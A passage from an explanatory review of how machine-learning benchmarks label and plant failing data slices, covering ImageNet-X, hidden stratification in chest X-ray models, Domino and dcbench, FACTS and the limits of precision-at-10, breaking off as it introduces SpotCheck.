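Annotators compared each image with three prototypes of its class, because it is hard to tell from one photograph whether a pose or a colour is unusual. The prototypes are the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. The labels therefore depend somewhat on a model, but the choice of ResNet-50 probably matters little, because 115 more accurate models classified the prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time.

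The annotator ticked every factor that distinguished the image from the prototypes:

- Position and visibility: pose, partial view, blocked by an object, blocked by a person, multiple objects.
- Size and light: smaller, larger, brighter, darker.
- Appearance and setting: background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style, subcategory (such as a minivan in the class "car").

The annotator then described the differences in a sentence and named the main one in a word. The 20 most common of these words, such as "close-up" and "grass", each fit one of the 16 factors, which suggests that the list misses few common differences, though it could still miss rare ones. One trained person annotated each image, and Idrissi and colleagues had several people review only a subset.

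Annotators ticked "pose" for 80% of validation images and "background" for 71%. Idrissi and colleagues then used a language model to compare the annotator's written description of each image with the ticked factors, and kept the closest match as the main difference. The table shows how much this step changes the counts.

| Factor | Images with the factor ticked | Images with it as the main factor |
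|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 |

Some of the main-factor groups are very small. With 41 images and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is more than seven points.

### The factors linked to the most errors

Idrissi and colleagues use the main factors to compute an error ratio:

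error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 2 means that the model's error rate on images with that factor is twice its overall error rate. A Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had an overall accuracy of 84%, or an error rate of 16%. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so its error rates on images with those factors were 32–34%.

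Results were similar across 2,200 models. Most struggled with subcategory, texture, shape, multiple objects and objects blocked by other objects, and did comparatively well on pose, pattern, colour and background. More training data improved accuracy on all factors, but techniques meant to increase robustness didn't clearly help. When Idrissi and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with different image alterations, random colour changes made it more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose.

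Despite the good results on pose, models may still fail on some poses. The pose label covers both an upside-down chair and one that is slightly off-centre, and most ImageNet photographs differ from their prototypes in pose. Labels with exact angles would separate these cases, and *ImageNet3D*, on Hugging Face, has them for objects in 200 categories.

Wrong class labels may also explain some errors. When Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones from earlier work, the originals were least accurate on the same factors on which models did poorly. If a photograph shows a desk and a monitor but the label names only the desk, a model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong even though the photograph shows one.

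### Why a factor label is not yet a slice label

Like other attributes, a factor marks a failing slice only for a model that does clearly worse on images with that factor. Two models can have the same error ratio on those images while only one has a failing slice. With a ratio of 2.1, a model with an overall error rate of 16% has an error rate of about 34% on the images, and the gap of 18 points is well above the 10-point margin in *Domino*. A model with the same ratio and an overall error rate of 5% has a gap of only 5.5 points, so the images are not a failing slice for it.

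Many factor groups in ImageNet-X also lack coherence. "Colour" means that an object differs in colour from the prototypes of its own class, so the group could include a green banana and a white car. Combining a factor with a type of object gives something closer to a slice. Idrissi and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer had trouble with partly hidden vessels and snakes but not with partly hidden clothing and household appliances. This result comes from few images, since only 140 validation images have occlusion by an object or a person as their main factor, an average of about eight for each of the 17 types of object they distinguish.

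Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that robustness benchmarks either annotate few slices or, like ImageNet-C and MetaShift, come without a trained model that is known to fail on them. ImageNet-X makes it easier to identify such failures, since Facebook Research distributes its annotations as a Python package and anyone can combine them with a public model's predictions. That would yield slice labels for the 16 factors ImageNet-X annotates, but not for failures outside them. Researchers who want to know in advance where a model fails can plant the failures themselves, for instance in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

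| Test | Size | Source of the annotation | What researchers score | A failure it cannot name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 75 versions of 50,000 images | the program that corrupts the image | errors relative to AlexNet | an unusual pose |
| BREEDS | four tasks, 68–260 ImageNet classes | ImageNet's own class labels | accuracy on held-out subclasses | objects in deep shadow |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 images, 313 classes | instructions to the photographer | accuracy, overall and by factor | cluttered scenes |
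| MetaShift | 12,868 sets, 410 classes | Visual Genome's annotations | accuracy in other contexts | blurred photographs |
| NICO++ | 60 classes in Yang and colleagues' version | one named context per photograph | accuracy in new contexts or worst-group accuracy | snow combined with poor light |
| ImageNet-X | 50,000 validation and 12,000 training images | one person's comparison with three prototypes | error ratio for each factor | one particular rotation |

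## Why do most benchmarks lack labels for the slices where models fail?

A chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung usually means that doctors have begun treating the patient. The labels in ChestX-ray14 do not separate these treated cases from untreated ones, which can be life-threatening. In 2019 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed that a model trained on the dataset was good at recognizing the treated cases and much worse at recognizing the untreated ones.

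They tested a public network that reproduces a published system for detecting 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain and found that 80% did.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was none.

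The overall AUC doesn't quite match the subset scores. If both subset scores were computed against the same X-rays of uncollapsed lungs, the overall AUC would be their weighted average, 0.91 when 80% of cases have a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't specify the comparison images, so we can be more confident that there is a gap between the subsets than of its size. The cause of the gap is also not fully clear. The model probably relied on the drain, but cases without one were also rarer, and their class labels may have been less accurate.

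### Three ways to find such subsets

In error auditing, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it, a person looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. The auditor doesn't have to guess beforehand which subsets matter, but may still miss a pattern, especially in a rare subset.

In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labels the test data with them. On pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, these labels showed that a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, an uncommon type, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. The method can't reveal a failure on a subclass that the expert left out. A list can also go out of date, for example when a new treatment leaves unfamiliar traces in the images.

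Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used algorithmic measurement, an early form of slice discovery. They clustered the test images of each class by the network's internal features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure hardly separated the subclasses, with metal implants in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one. They could tell that the method had worked on the first dataset and not the second only because they had a radiologist's subclass labels for both.

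### Drains and newer models

ChestX-ray14's lack of drain labels complicated Kale and Bajwa's 2026 audit, in which two vision-language models missed every collapsed lung. To check whether the models represented the condition internally, Kale and Bajwa trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input. For Lingshu, the model that had detected the most collapsed lungs, the probe's AUC was 0.79 on all cases but 0.60 on those without a visible drain. The AUC also fell on those cases for the other three models they probed.

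The probes therefore probably detected the drain to some extent. But the drain-free set contained only 92 images, and a model, not a radiologist, had selected them. When Kale and Bajwa removed the component of the internal state that encoded the drain, the AUC changed by at most 0.067, so the drain is unlikely to explain everything.

They put more weight on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists outlined each collapsed lung. The same two models missed all 432 sampled cases, while Lingshu detected 86%. An outline confirms that the lung is collapsed, but there may still be a drain next to it. SIIM-ACR annotates only the collapsed lung, so its labels can't be used to score models separately on untreated patients either.

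### What existing benchmarks provide

To test a slice-discovery method, Eyuboglu and colleagues need a labelled dataset, a model trained on it, and labels for coherent slices on which the model does worse. They value robustness benchmarks for labelling important slices, but consider them insufficient for evaluating slice-discovery methods systematically. They object that some benchmarks, such as WILDS, annotate only a small number of slices, while others come without a trained model that is known to fail on the annotated slices. The missing model is the easier problem to solve, because anyone can train one.

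For some tasks, a label on the whole image isn't enough. When a program locates or outlines objects, a failure may involve a single object and its position relative to others, such as a bicycle behind a car. Zhang and colleagues, who study such programs and developed *GH-ESD*, criticized Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++ in 2025 for relying on whole-image labels.

### Dataset makers choose annotations before they know the failures

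A dataset's makers usually decide what to record before anyone trains a model on it. Plumb and colleagues point out that to collect the right metadata, a developer would have to anticipate every relevant type of systematic error. They add that metadata are much less common in applied work than in benchmarks. ChestX-ray14 has labels for 14 medical conditions, so chest drains, which are not conditions, were unlikely to be annotated.

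Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 examples of failing slices from earlier research, and some involve properties that few people would have thought to record. Melanoma detectors relied on the violet ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots. Programs that predicted gender from iris photographs may have been detecting mascara. A column for ink or mascara is easy to add once someone has found the problem.

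Labels from routine medical work also miss some findings, because radiologists often leave out those that matter little for treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that this affected MURA, which labels X-rays only as normal or abnormal. When a radiologist reviewed the images, only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 on such cases, compared with 0.91 overall.

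Sometimes the finer labels exist but researchers don't use them. In a longer version of their paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses. Its makers reported results only for the broadest categories.

### A new model may fail on different slices

Labels for failing slices become outdated when the model changes. In the longer paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 subclasses grouped into 20 superclasses. They trained a network to name the superclass, then removed 75% of the mountain and dolphin photographs from the training set and trained again.

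| Training data | Accuracy on mountains | Accuracy on their whole superclass |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 90% | 87% |
| 75% of mountains and dolphins removed | 71% | 82% |

In the second case, the network did about 14 points worse on mountains than on the rest of the superclass, more than *Domino*'s 10-point margin. The test photographs and their "mountain" labels were the same in both cases, but "failing slice" would have been a correct label only for the second network.

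Some models may not fail on collapsed lungs without a drain. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, the less dangerous form of collapsed lung. They counted an AUC drop of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and their results ruled out a drop that large on cases without a drain.

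This is good, though limited, evidence that the failure is avoidable. Seah's contact address is at the company that sells the system, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The earlier model was also tested on a different dataset, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Seah and colleagues attribute the system's resilience to its detailed training labels. Of the four subgroups they tested, performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without labels in training. They consider this evidence only circumstantial because collapsed lungs are also harder to see on X-rays of these patients.

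Different sizes of the same model can also perform differently. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, MedGemma detected 38% of collapsed lungs with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) and 57% with 27 billion. Qwen2.5-VL, given about ten times as many parameters, improved only from 0% to 4%. To keep slice labels up to date, someone would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

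### There are too many candidate slices

A benchmark maker could try to check every group on which a model might fail. Plumb and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real data, because nobody can list all the coherent subsets of a dataset. Even a fixed list of attributes gives a very large number of candidates. CelebA has 40 attributes, each either present or absent. The number of slices defined by one, two or three attribute values is

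40 × 2 + 780 × 4 + 9,880 × 8 = 82,240

where 780 is the number of pairs of attributes and 9,880 the number of triples. Combinations of four values would add almost 1.5 million more.

These tests require no new annotation because the attribute labels already exist, but they produce many false alarms. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy on all 82,240 slices. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, about 4,100 slices will appear to fail. The number would be somewhat lower in practice because some combinations contain few or no images. The false alarms would also overlap, since chance errors among people with glasses, for example, could make several narrower slices with glasses appear to fail too.

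The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Seah and colleagues used it for their eight comparisons, so each result had to be significant at the 0.625% level. With 82,240 tests, the required level would be about 0.00006%. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the images in a slice and 80% of the rest. In a single one-sided test, the slice would need about 45 images for this difference to be significant, but with the correction for 82,240 tests it would need about 380.

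Researchers could instead retest the 4,100 suspicious slices on fresh images. At the 5% level, about 200 false alarms would remain, and the researchers would have to set aside a second test set.

### Failing slices are often small

Even if someone names the right slice, the benchmark needs enough examples of it. If a model's accuracy on n images is p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

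The table applies this to a model with 80% accuracy on the slice. The last column gives the size of a randomly collected test set that would contain enough examples if the slice made up 1% of all images.

| Images in the slice | Margin of error | Size of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14.3 points | 3,000 |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 10,000 |
| 246 | ±5.0 points | 24,600 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 100,000 |

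With 30 images, the margin of error is larger than the 10-point gap that *Domino* uses to define a failing slice. A benchmark with so few examples could easily mislabel a slice.

Large datasets can also have too few cases of a particular kind. When Kale and Bajwa tried to balance their test set from ChestX-ray14 by diagnostic finding, sex and age, they had only five cases of pneumonia in men aged 80 or older. They dropped pneumonia from the audit and merged the two oldest age bands.

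Seah and colleagues had only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax, in which a lung collapses and the organs in the middle of the chest shift. The system did significantly better on tension cases without a drain than on tension cases overall. They found this counterintuitive and suspect that a few unusual images caused it.

A small slice can still give clear evidence of a failure if the model rarely makes mistakes elsewhere. The hip-fracture model missed about 10% of the 38 subtle fractures but only 1.9% of all fractures. At the overall rate, we would expect it to miss fewer than one of the 38, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the margin of error on the slice is about 9.5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

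### Annotation needs money and experts

In the longer paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that manual labelling is often prohibitively expensive. Medical researchers therefore tend to use partly automatic labels or label only a short list of findings, and both can reduce accuracy on important subsets.

Seah and colleagues show how much work careful labels require. Three chest radiologists each independently assessed the same 2,568 examinations. They could consult earlier and later scans and medical reports, and an algorithm combined their answers, accounting for each radiologist's accuracy. This provided labels for two forms of collapsed lung and three of the four subgroups. A trainee radiologist labelled the patients' positions separately.

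Some of this work may be avoidable. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied models that detect toxic comments and let an algorithm choose which of their errors an annotator should check. On several slices, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice labels. But people had defined these slices beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that an annotator would recognize a slice nobody had described.

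### Can developers list the risk groups in advance?

Experts can predict some failures, so developers could label the groups at risk before testing. In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, a committee of developers, pathologists and other researchers recommends this for software that analyses images of tissue (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022).

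Homeyer and colleagues advise developers to first define the software's intended use, including the images it may encounter. Developers should then name the relevant subsets, such as disease variants, demographic groups and types of scanner, and collect enough images of each to keep the margin of error acceptably small. Their list of possible differences between images ranges from the patient's ethnicity to air bubbles and pen marks on the slide. They say the US Food and Drug Administration also expects separate results for relevant subsets, but neither US nor EU rules clearly specify how to meet or verify such requirements.

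This approach works where experts already know what makes a case difficult. The hip-fracture results came from a list of fracture types and locations. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, notes that failures often appear only when someone splits the results by properties such as tumour grade, treatment or scanner. A failure found in one model can also be tested for in later models. For example, Seah and colleagues tested cases without a drain after the 2019 audit.

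A list of groups doesn't show which of them a model will fail on, and it may omit the most important one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined models that classify regions of mammograms. Neither race nor breast density, both natural choices for a list, was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Misses were more likely with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjusting for density, race and age. A radiologist could well have listed it, but a developer who checked only demographic groups would not have found the problem.

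Homeyer and colleagues call identifying the subsets at risk "a major challenge". In the checklist in their preprint, *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), they advise developers to look for additional subsets during data collection. They consider missing metadata hard or impossible to obtain afterwards. An annotator can look for a drain in an old X-ray, but may have no way to find out which scanner produced a tissue image.

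The advice is also easier to follow for a medical product than for a public benchmark. A tissue classifier has an intended use that limits which images and subsets matter, while researchers use ImageNet and CelebA for many purposes. Homeyer and colleagues also want developers to use a test set only once, on a finished system, and ideally to keep it unpublished so that nobody can tune a model to it. A shared benchmark can't meet these conditions, so developers who follow the advice may produce well-labelled test sets that other researchers can't use.

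## How are failures planted in real data to test slice discovery?

When researchers plant a failing slice, they know which images belong to it, so they can automatically score how well a slice-discovery method finds it. Because they define the slice with labels the dataset already has, the test requires no new annotation.

### Minority groups as the right answer

The easiest approach is to reuse the minority groups of a spurious-correlation dataset. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tests a slice-discovery method of the same name on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. A method should return two slices on Waterbirds (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) and one on CelebA (blond men).

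The dataset built from NICO++ has six classes and six contexts, with photographs sampled so that each context appears mostly with one class. Each class therefore has five unusual contexts, which makes 30 slices in total. The dataset has three versions, in which 75%, 90% or 95% of the photographs in a context show its matching class.

FACTS first trains a new model with a strong penalty on large weights, so the model learns little besides the shortcut. This model makes confident mistakes on images that break the pattern, such as birds photographed in water when most birds in the training set are on grass. FACTS then clusters the images of each class by the model's scores and by their CLIP embeddings.

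The table gives precision-at-10, averaged over all known slices. Each known slice gets the score of the candidate that matches it best.

| Dataset | FACTS | Domino | Failure Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NICO++ (75%) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ (90%) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++ (95%) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy to show which of the two best methods is better. The CelebA score also depends on only ten images, because there is only one slice to find.

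Failure Directions scores only 0.19 on NICO++, but that is almost the highest score it could get, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of its search. The method trains a simple classifier to predict the model's errors and returns one candidate slice per class. Each of the candidate's ten images can belong to only one of the class's five slices, so the five scores add up to at most 1 and their average can't exceed 0.20.

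Yenamandra and colleagues look for groups that break the correlation, including groups the original model gets right, so these minority groups are also not failing slices in the strict sense. On NICO++, they did confirm that an ordinary model was less accurate on the minority groups, and that the gap widened as the correlation grew stronger.

### Domino's recipe for planting a slice

Existing minority groups provide few slices, and all of the same type. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead wrote a program that creates test cases from any dataset with a class hierarchy or detailed annotations. They call each test case, with its dataset, trained model and slice labels, a setting. The program works in four steps:

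1. Choose a target, which is the class the model should detect, and define a slice by another label in the dataset. The label has a name, so the slice is coherent.
2. Change the dataset so that a model will probably do badly on the slice.
3. Train a model on the changed dataset.
4. Keep the setting only if accuracy is more than 10 points lower inside the slice than outside it.

There are three ways to change the dataset, which correspond to common causes of failure in earlier research.

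| Slice type | What the program controls | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | the share of a subclass within its class | 1–10% | photographs taken at night |
| Correlation | the correlation between the target and another attribute | 0.2–0.8 | collapsed lungs and chest drains |
| Noisy label | the share of wrong labels in a subclass | 1–30% | scans from one type of machine |

To plant a correlation slice, the program leaves out images until the target and the attribute have the required correlation r. The number of images with both is

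n_both = (n_target × n_attribute) / n + r × n × s_target × s_attribute

where n is the size of the dataset and each s is a standard deviation. Take 10,000 portraits in which half of the people wear lipstick, the target, and half wear a necklace, the attribute. Both standard deviations are 0.5. For a correlation of 0.6, the dataset needs 2,500 + 1,500 = 4,000 people with both. Another 1,000 wear only lipstick and 1,000 only a necklace. These 2,000 portraits, in which target and attribute disagree, form the slice.

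In this example, the slice would have 4,000 images at a correlation of 0.2 and 1,000 at a correlation of 0.8. Even the smaller is 10% of the data, so a correlation slice can be much larger than the rare subsets that worry medical researchers. The slice also combines two opposite groups, and a person looking at both might not see what they have in common without knowing about the correlation.

Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so the wrong labels in a noisy-label slice may also occur in the test data. If they do, some of the predictions recorded as mistakes are correct.

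The photographs come from CelebA and ImageNet. The medical data are chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), in which the models look for seizures. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images from a Boston hospital. There are 1,235 settings in total, each with its own trained model.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
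| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

### When planting doesn't work

A model may not learn the failure that researchers try to plant. Plumb and colleagues deliberately mislabelled groups of COCO photographs in the training set, such as those showing elephants with people. The models learned every planted failure in only 65 of the 90 sets.

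Models were less likely to fail as intended on narrow slices, defined by two objects instead of one, when several failures were planted at once. Narrow slices made up 54% of the successfully planted failures in models with one planted slice, compared with 40% in models with three. Discarding the unsuccessful cases therefore leaves too many broad slices, which favours methods that are good at finding them. Domino's 10-point rule could skew its settings in a similar way.

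Checking accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. A model may seem to fail on all elephants with people when it fails only on a narrower subset, such as elephants that people are riding. Without a label for riding, nobody can check this. A method that found exactly the elephants with riders would have high precision but would seem to have missed part of the slice.

### How Domino searches

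Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed alongside the framework, searches validation data for groups of errors. For photographs, it uses joint embeddings of images and text from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For X-rays and EEG recordings, the researchers trained their own embeddings on the data and the doctors' reports.

Next, Domino fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a mixture of hidden groups. It uses 25 groups. Each has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which group each example belongs to and updating the groups. It tries to maximize

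Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × [P(y_i | j) × P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ

where i runs over the examples and j over the groups, z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the model's prediction.

The weight γ (gamma) controls the balance between coherence and error. At γ = 0, Domino groups inputs only by their embeddings, so the images in a group tend to look alike, but the model may classify most of them correctly. At a high γ, each group tends to contain one kind of error, but the images may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments. They advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

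Domino returns the groups in which labels and predictions differ most. For example, a group would rank high if 90% of its images show cars but the classifier predicts "car" for only 30%. Because Domino's mixture model treats labels and predictions separately, it can also distinguish missed cars from false alarms. Spotlight uses only the size of the classifier's loss, which can be the same for both.

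Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the most common class, which leaves what distinguishes the group from that class. Then it picks the phrase whose embedding best fits this difference. For ImageNet, the candidates are "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

### What Domino found

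Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. A slice counts as found if some candidate's precision exceeds a threshold, so these percentages depend on the threshold. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a post about the work, acknowledges that Domino still misses over 60% of the slices.

Eyuboglu and colleagues gave several slicing algorithms the same embeddings to isolate the effect of Domino's mixture model. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mean precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

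However, a much simpler baseline beat Domino on correlation slices in photographs. It sorts the examples into the cells of a confusion matrix (correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections) and doesn't use embeddings.

In the lipstick example, if a model relies on necklaces to detect lipstick, most of its false positives will be people with a necklace and no lipstick, and most of its false negatives will be people with lipstick and no necklace. Those two cells of the confusion matrix therefore contain much of the planted slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

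The baseline doesn't identify the necklace as the cause, but precision-at-10 doesn't require that. Correlation slices also make up 57% of the trained settings, so an average over all settings heavily weights a task that a method may be able to do without searching the embedding space.

Rare slices were generally the hardest type to find in the original experiments, though Yu and colleagues later measured higher precision for Domino on rare slices than on correlation slices. Slices were also harder to find when the planted effect was weak, for example when the correlation was low.

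The next table shows how often Domino's description of a slice in photographs matched the slice's name or a synonym.

| Slice type | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases. But every planted slice has a name, because the researchers defined it with an existing label. A natural slice may be harder to describe in a word. Domino found a slice of car interiors, for example, but a developer might not learn enough about the images from the word "interior".

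### Precision-at-10 on an example

In one released setting of dcbench, the public version of the framework, the model detects food and the planted slice is hay, which ImageNet's hierarchy classifies as food. Suppose a method returns five candidates for this setting, with the following invented results.

| Candidate | Its ten highest-ranked images | Images of hay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly hay bales | 7 | 0.7 |
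| B | bowls of soup | 0 | 0.0 |
| C | fields and salads | 2 | 0.2 |
| D | food in dim light | 0 | 0.0 |
| E | no clear pattern | 1 | 0.1 |

Candidate A matches best, so the method scores 0.7. If there were a second planted slice with a best match of 0.3, the overall score would be 0.5. In general,

precision-at-10 = (1 / number of known slices) × Σ over known slices of [ max over candidates of (members among the top ten / 10) ]

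Now suppose the model's accuracy is 50% on food in dim light and 90% on other food. Candidate D is then a real failing slice that a developer would want to know about. But nobody labelled it, so it adds nothing to the score. A method that returned only candidate D would score zero, the same as one that returned ten random images without hay. The measure's main flaw is that it can penalize a method for finding a serious natural failure instead of the planted one.

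The measure doesn't penalize false alarms either. The method would still score 0.7 even if candidates B and E were useless. To count false alarms, researchers need a complete list of the model's failures, which Plumb and colleagues obtained by using synthetic images.

A method that returns more candidate groups is also more likely to get a good match by chance. FACTS returns 36 per class. If the photographs of a NICO++ class were spread evenly over the six contexts, a random set of ten would contain 1.7 images from a given context on average, a score of 0.17. The best of 36 random sets would contain about 4.4, a score of 0.44. The actual mix of test images may differ, but a fair comparison has to account for the number of candidates.

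Precision-at-10 also covers only a small part of a large slice. On the version of NICO++ with the strongest correlation, Yenamandra and colleagues took as many top-ranked images from the best candidate as the known slice contains. On average, these images included 34% of the slice with FACTS and only 15% with Domino. Ten good images may be enough for a developer who wants to inspect a few examples, but these lower figures matter more for retraining the model on the whole slice.

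In 2026, Konforti and colleagues still used precision-at-10 with the same matching rule. They also measured how common members of the known slice are in the whole matched candidate, not just in its top ten images. This addresses the small sample of images but not the unlabelled failures.

### Simulated models

A trained model may have coherent failures besides the planted one, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created another 1,603 settings with simulated models, which let them control where the errors occur.

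A simulated model draws a random prediction for each input instead of analyzing it. The probabilities depend only on the true class and on whether the input belongs to the slice. For photographs, the prediction is right about 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. For X-rays and EEG recordings, accuracy outside the slice is about 80%. The errors outside the slice are random, so a method probably has no other coherent failure to find.

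The planted slice can still be hard to find among these random errors. If the slice makes up 2% of 10,000 photographs, the simulated model makes about 120 mistakes inside it and 2,450 outside it, so fewer than one in 20 mistakes belong to the slice.

Methods often score higher on simulated models than on trained ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated models having no competing failures, but they also expect accuracy on the slice to drop less in trained models. Because the two kinds of model differ in both ways, the difference in scores does not show how often methods lose points for finding real but unlabelled failures.

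Support for one of the main claims about Domino, that embeddings trained on text as well as inputs work better, depends on whether the test uses simulated or trained models. With simulated models, these embeddings improved precision-at-10 over the best alternative by 9 points on photographs, 7 on X-rays and 17 on EEG recordings. With trained models on photographs, CLIP, which is trained on text and images, did no better than BiT, an image-only network. Both did nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own embedding, which Spotlight and GEORGE normally use. So for photographs, the evidence for using a large external network is clearer than the evidence for training on text, although Domino still needs text to describe the slices.

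Simulated models also have limits as test cases. They have no internal layers, so researchers can't use them to test a method that relies on the classifier's own embedding. Their errors inside the slice are random, whereas a real model may fail on hay mainly when it is loose or far from the camera. Trained models are more realistic in this respect, but Plumb and colleagues consider it an open question whether the failures planted in them resemble natural ones.

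### The public release and its audit

Each slice-discovery setting in dcbench comes with the trained model, its predictions, the embeddings and slice labels for the test images, so researchers can test a new method without training any classifiers.

The number of public settings is less clear. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes the benchmark as having all 1,235 models, but Stanford AI Lab announced the release of 984. That matches the number of trained settings for photographs, so the release probably left out the medical ones. The documentation of dcbench lists 1,023 slice-discovery problems, while Yu and colleagues counted 886 settings in the official repository. Their count includes all 520 correlation settings but only 118 rare and 248 noisy-label ones, together 98 fewer than in the original paper.

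Papers also disagree on how many slices are planted in each setting. The public benchmark contains some settings with one slice and others with more. The hay setting, for example, has one named slice, but Yu and colleagues found that many of the public settings have more than one. Eyuboglu and colleagues also describe one or more slices per setting. Plumb and colleagues, however, write that the benchmark uses only models with a single planted failure, and warn that this may make slice-discovery methods look better than they are.

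Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as one failure. A single correlation between collapsed lungs and chest drains can produce two groups, collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. Eyuboglu and colleagues treat these as two slices when they define the problem but as one when they explain how to plant a correlation.

When Yu and colleagues checked the 886 settings, they found a more serious problem. The model did better on some of the labelled "error slices" than on the data overall, though they don't say how many. These slices don't meet the benchmark's own definition of a failure, and their labels can lower a good method's score, because a method that correctly ignores a slice on which the model does well may get close to zero for it.

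The cause is unclear, but combining two groups before checking their accuracy could produce such labels. In the lipstick example, suppose the model is right for 55% of people who wear only lipstick, 95% of those who wear only a necklace, and 90% of everyone else. The first two groups are equally large, so their combined accuracy is 75%, which is 15 points below the rest and enough to pass the 10-point rule. Yet the model is more accurate on people who wear only a necklace than on the whole dataset, where its accuracy is 87%.

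Yu and colleagues dealt with the problem by scoring methods only on the slice where the model does worst in each setting. This avoids penalizing a method for ignoring the better slices, but it does not guarantee that the worst slice is 10 points below the rest. It also changes the test, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original results for Domino.

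## What can be measured when every failure is known?

Researchers cannot calculate what share of a model's failures a method finds, or what share of the slices it reports are false alarms, if the model may have natural failing slices besides the planted ones. Plumb and colleagues created SpotCheck to measure both. It generates pictures of simple shapes and uses them to train models whose failures the researchers know in advance.

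Scoring a method by how badly the model does on the sets it returns, without comparing those sets to the true slices, is misleading. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of zebras. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the photographs of zebras with people. A method that picks out the other 10% returns a set with zero accuracy, and a user could conclude that the model fails whenever a zebra appears with a person. To notice the mistake, the user would have to see the photographs that the model got right.

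### How SpotCheck defines a failing slice

Every picture has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. The program builds the picture from a fixed list of features, each with two possible values.

| Part of the picture | Feature | Values |
|---|---|---|
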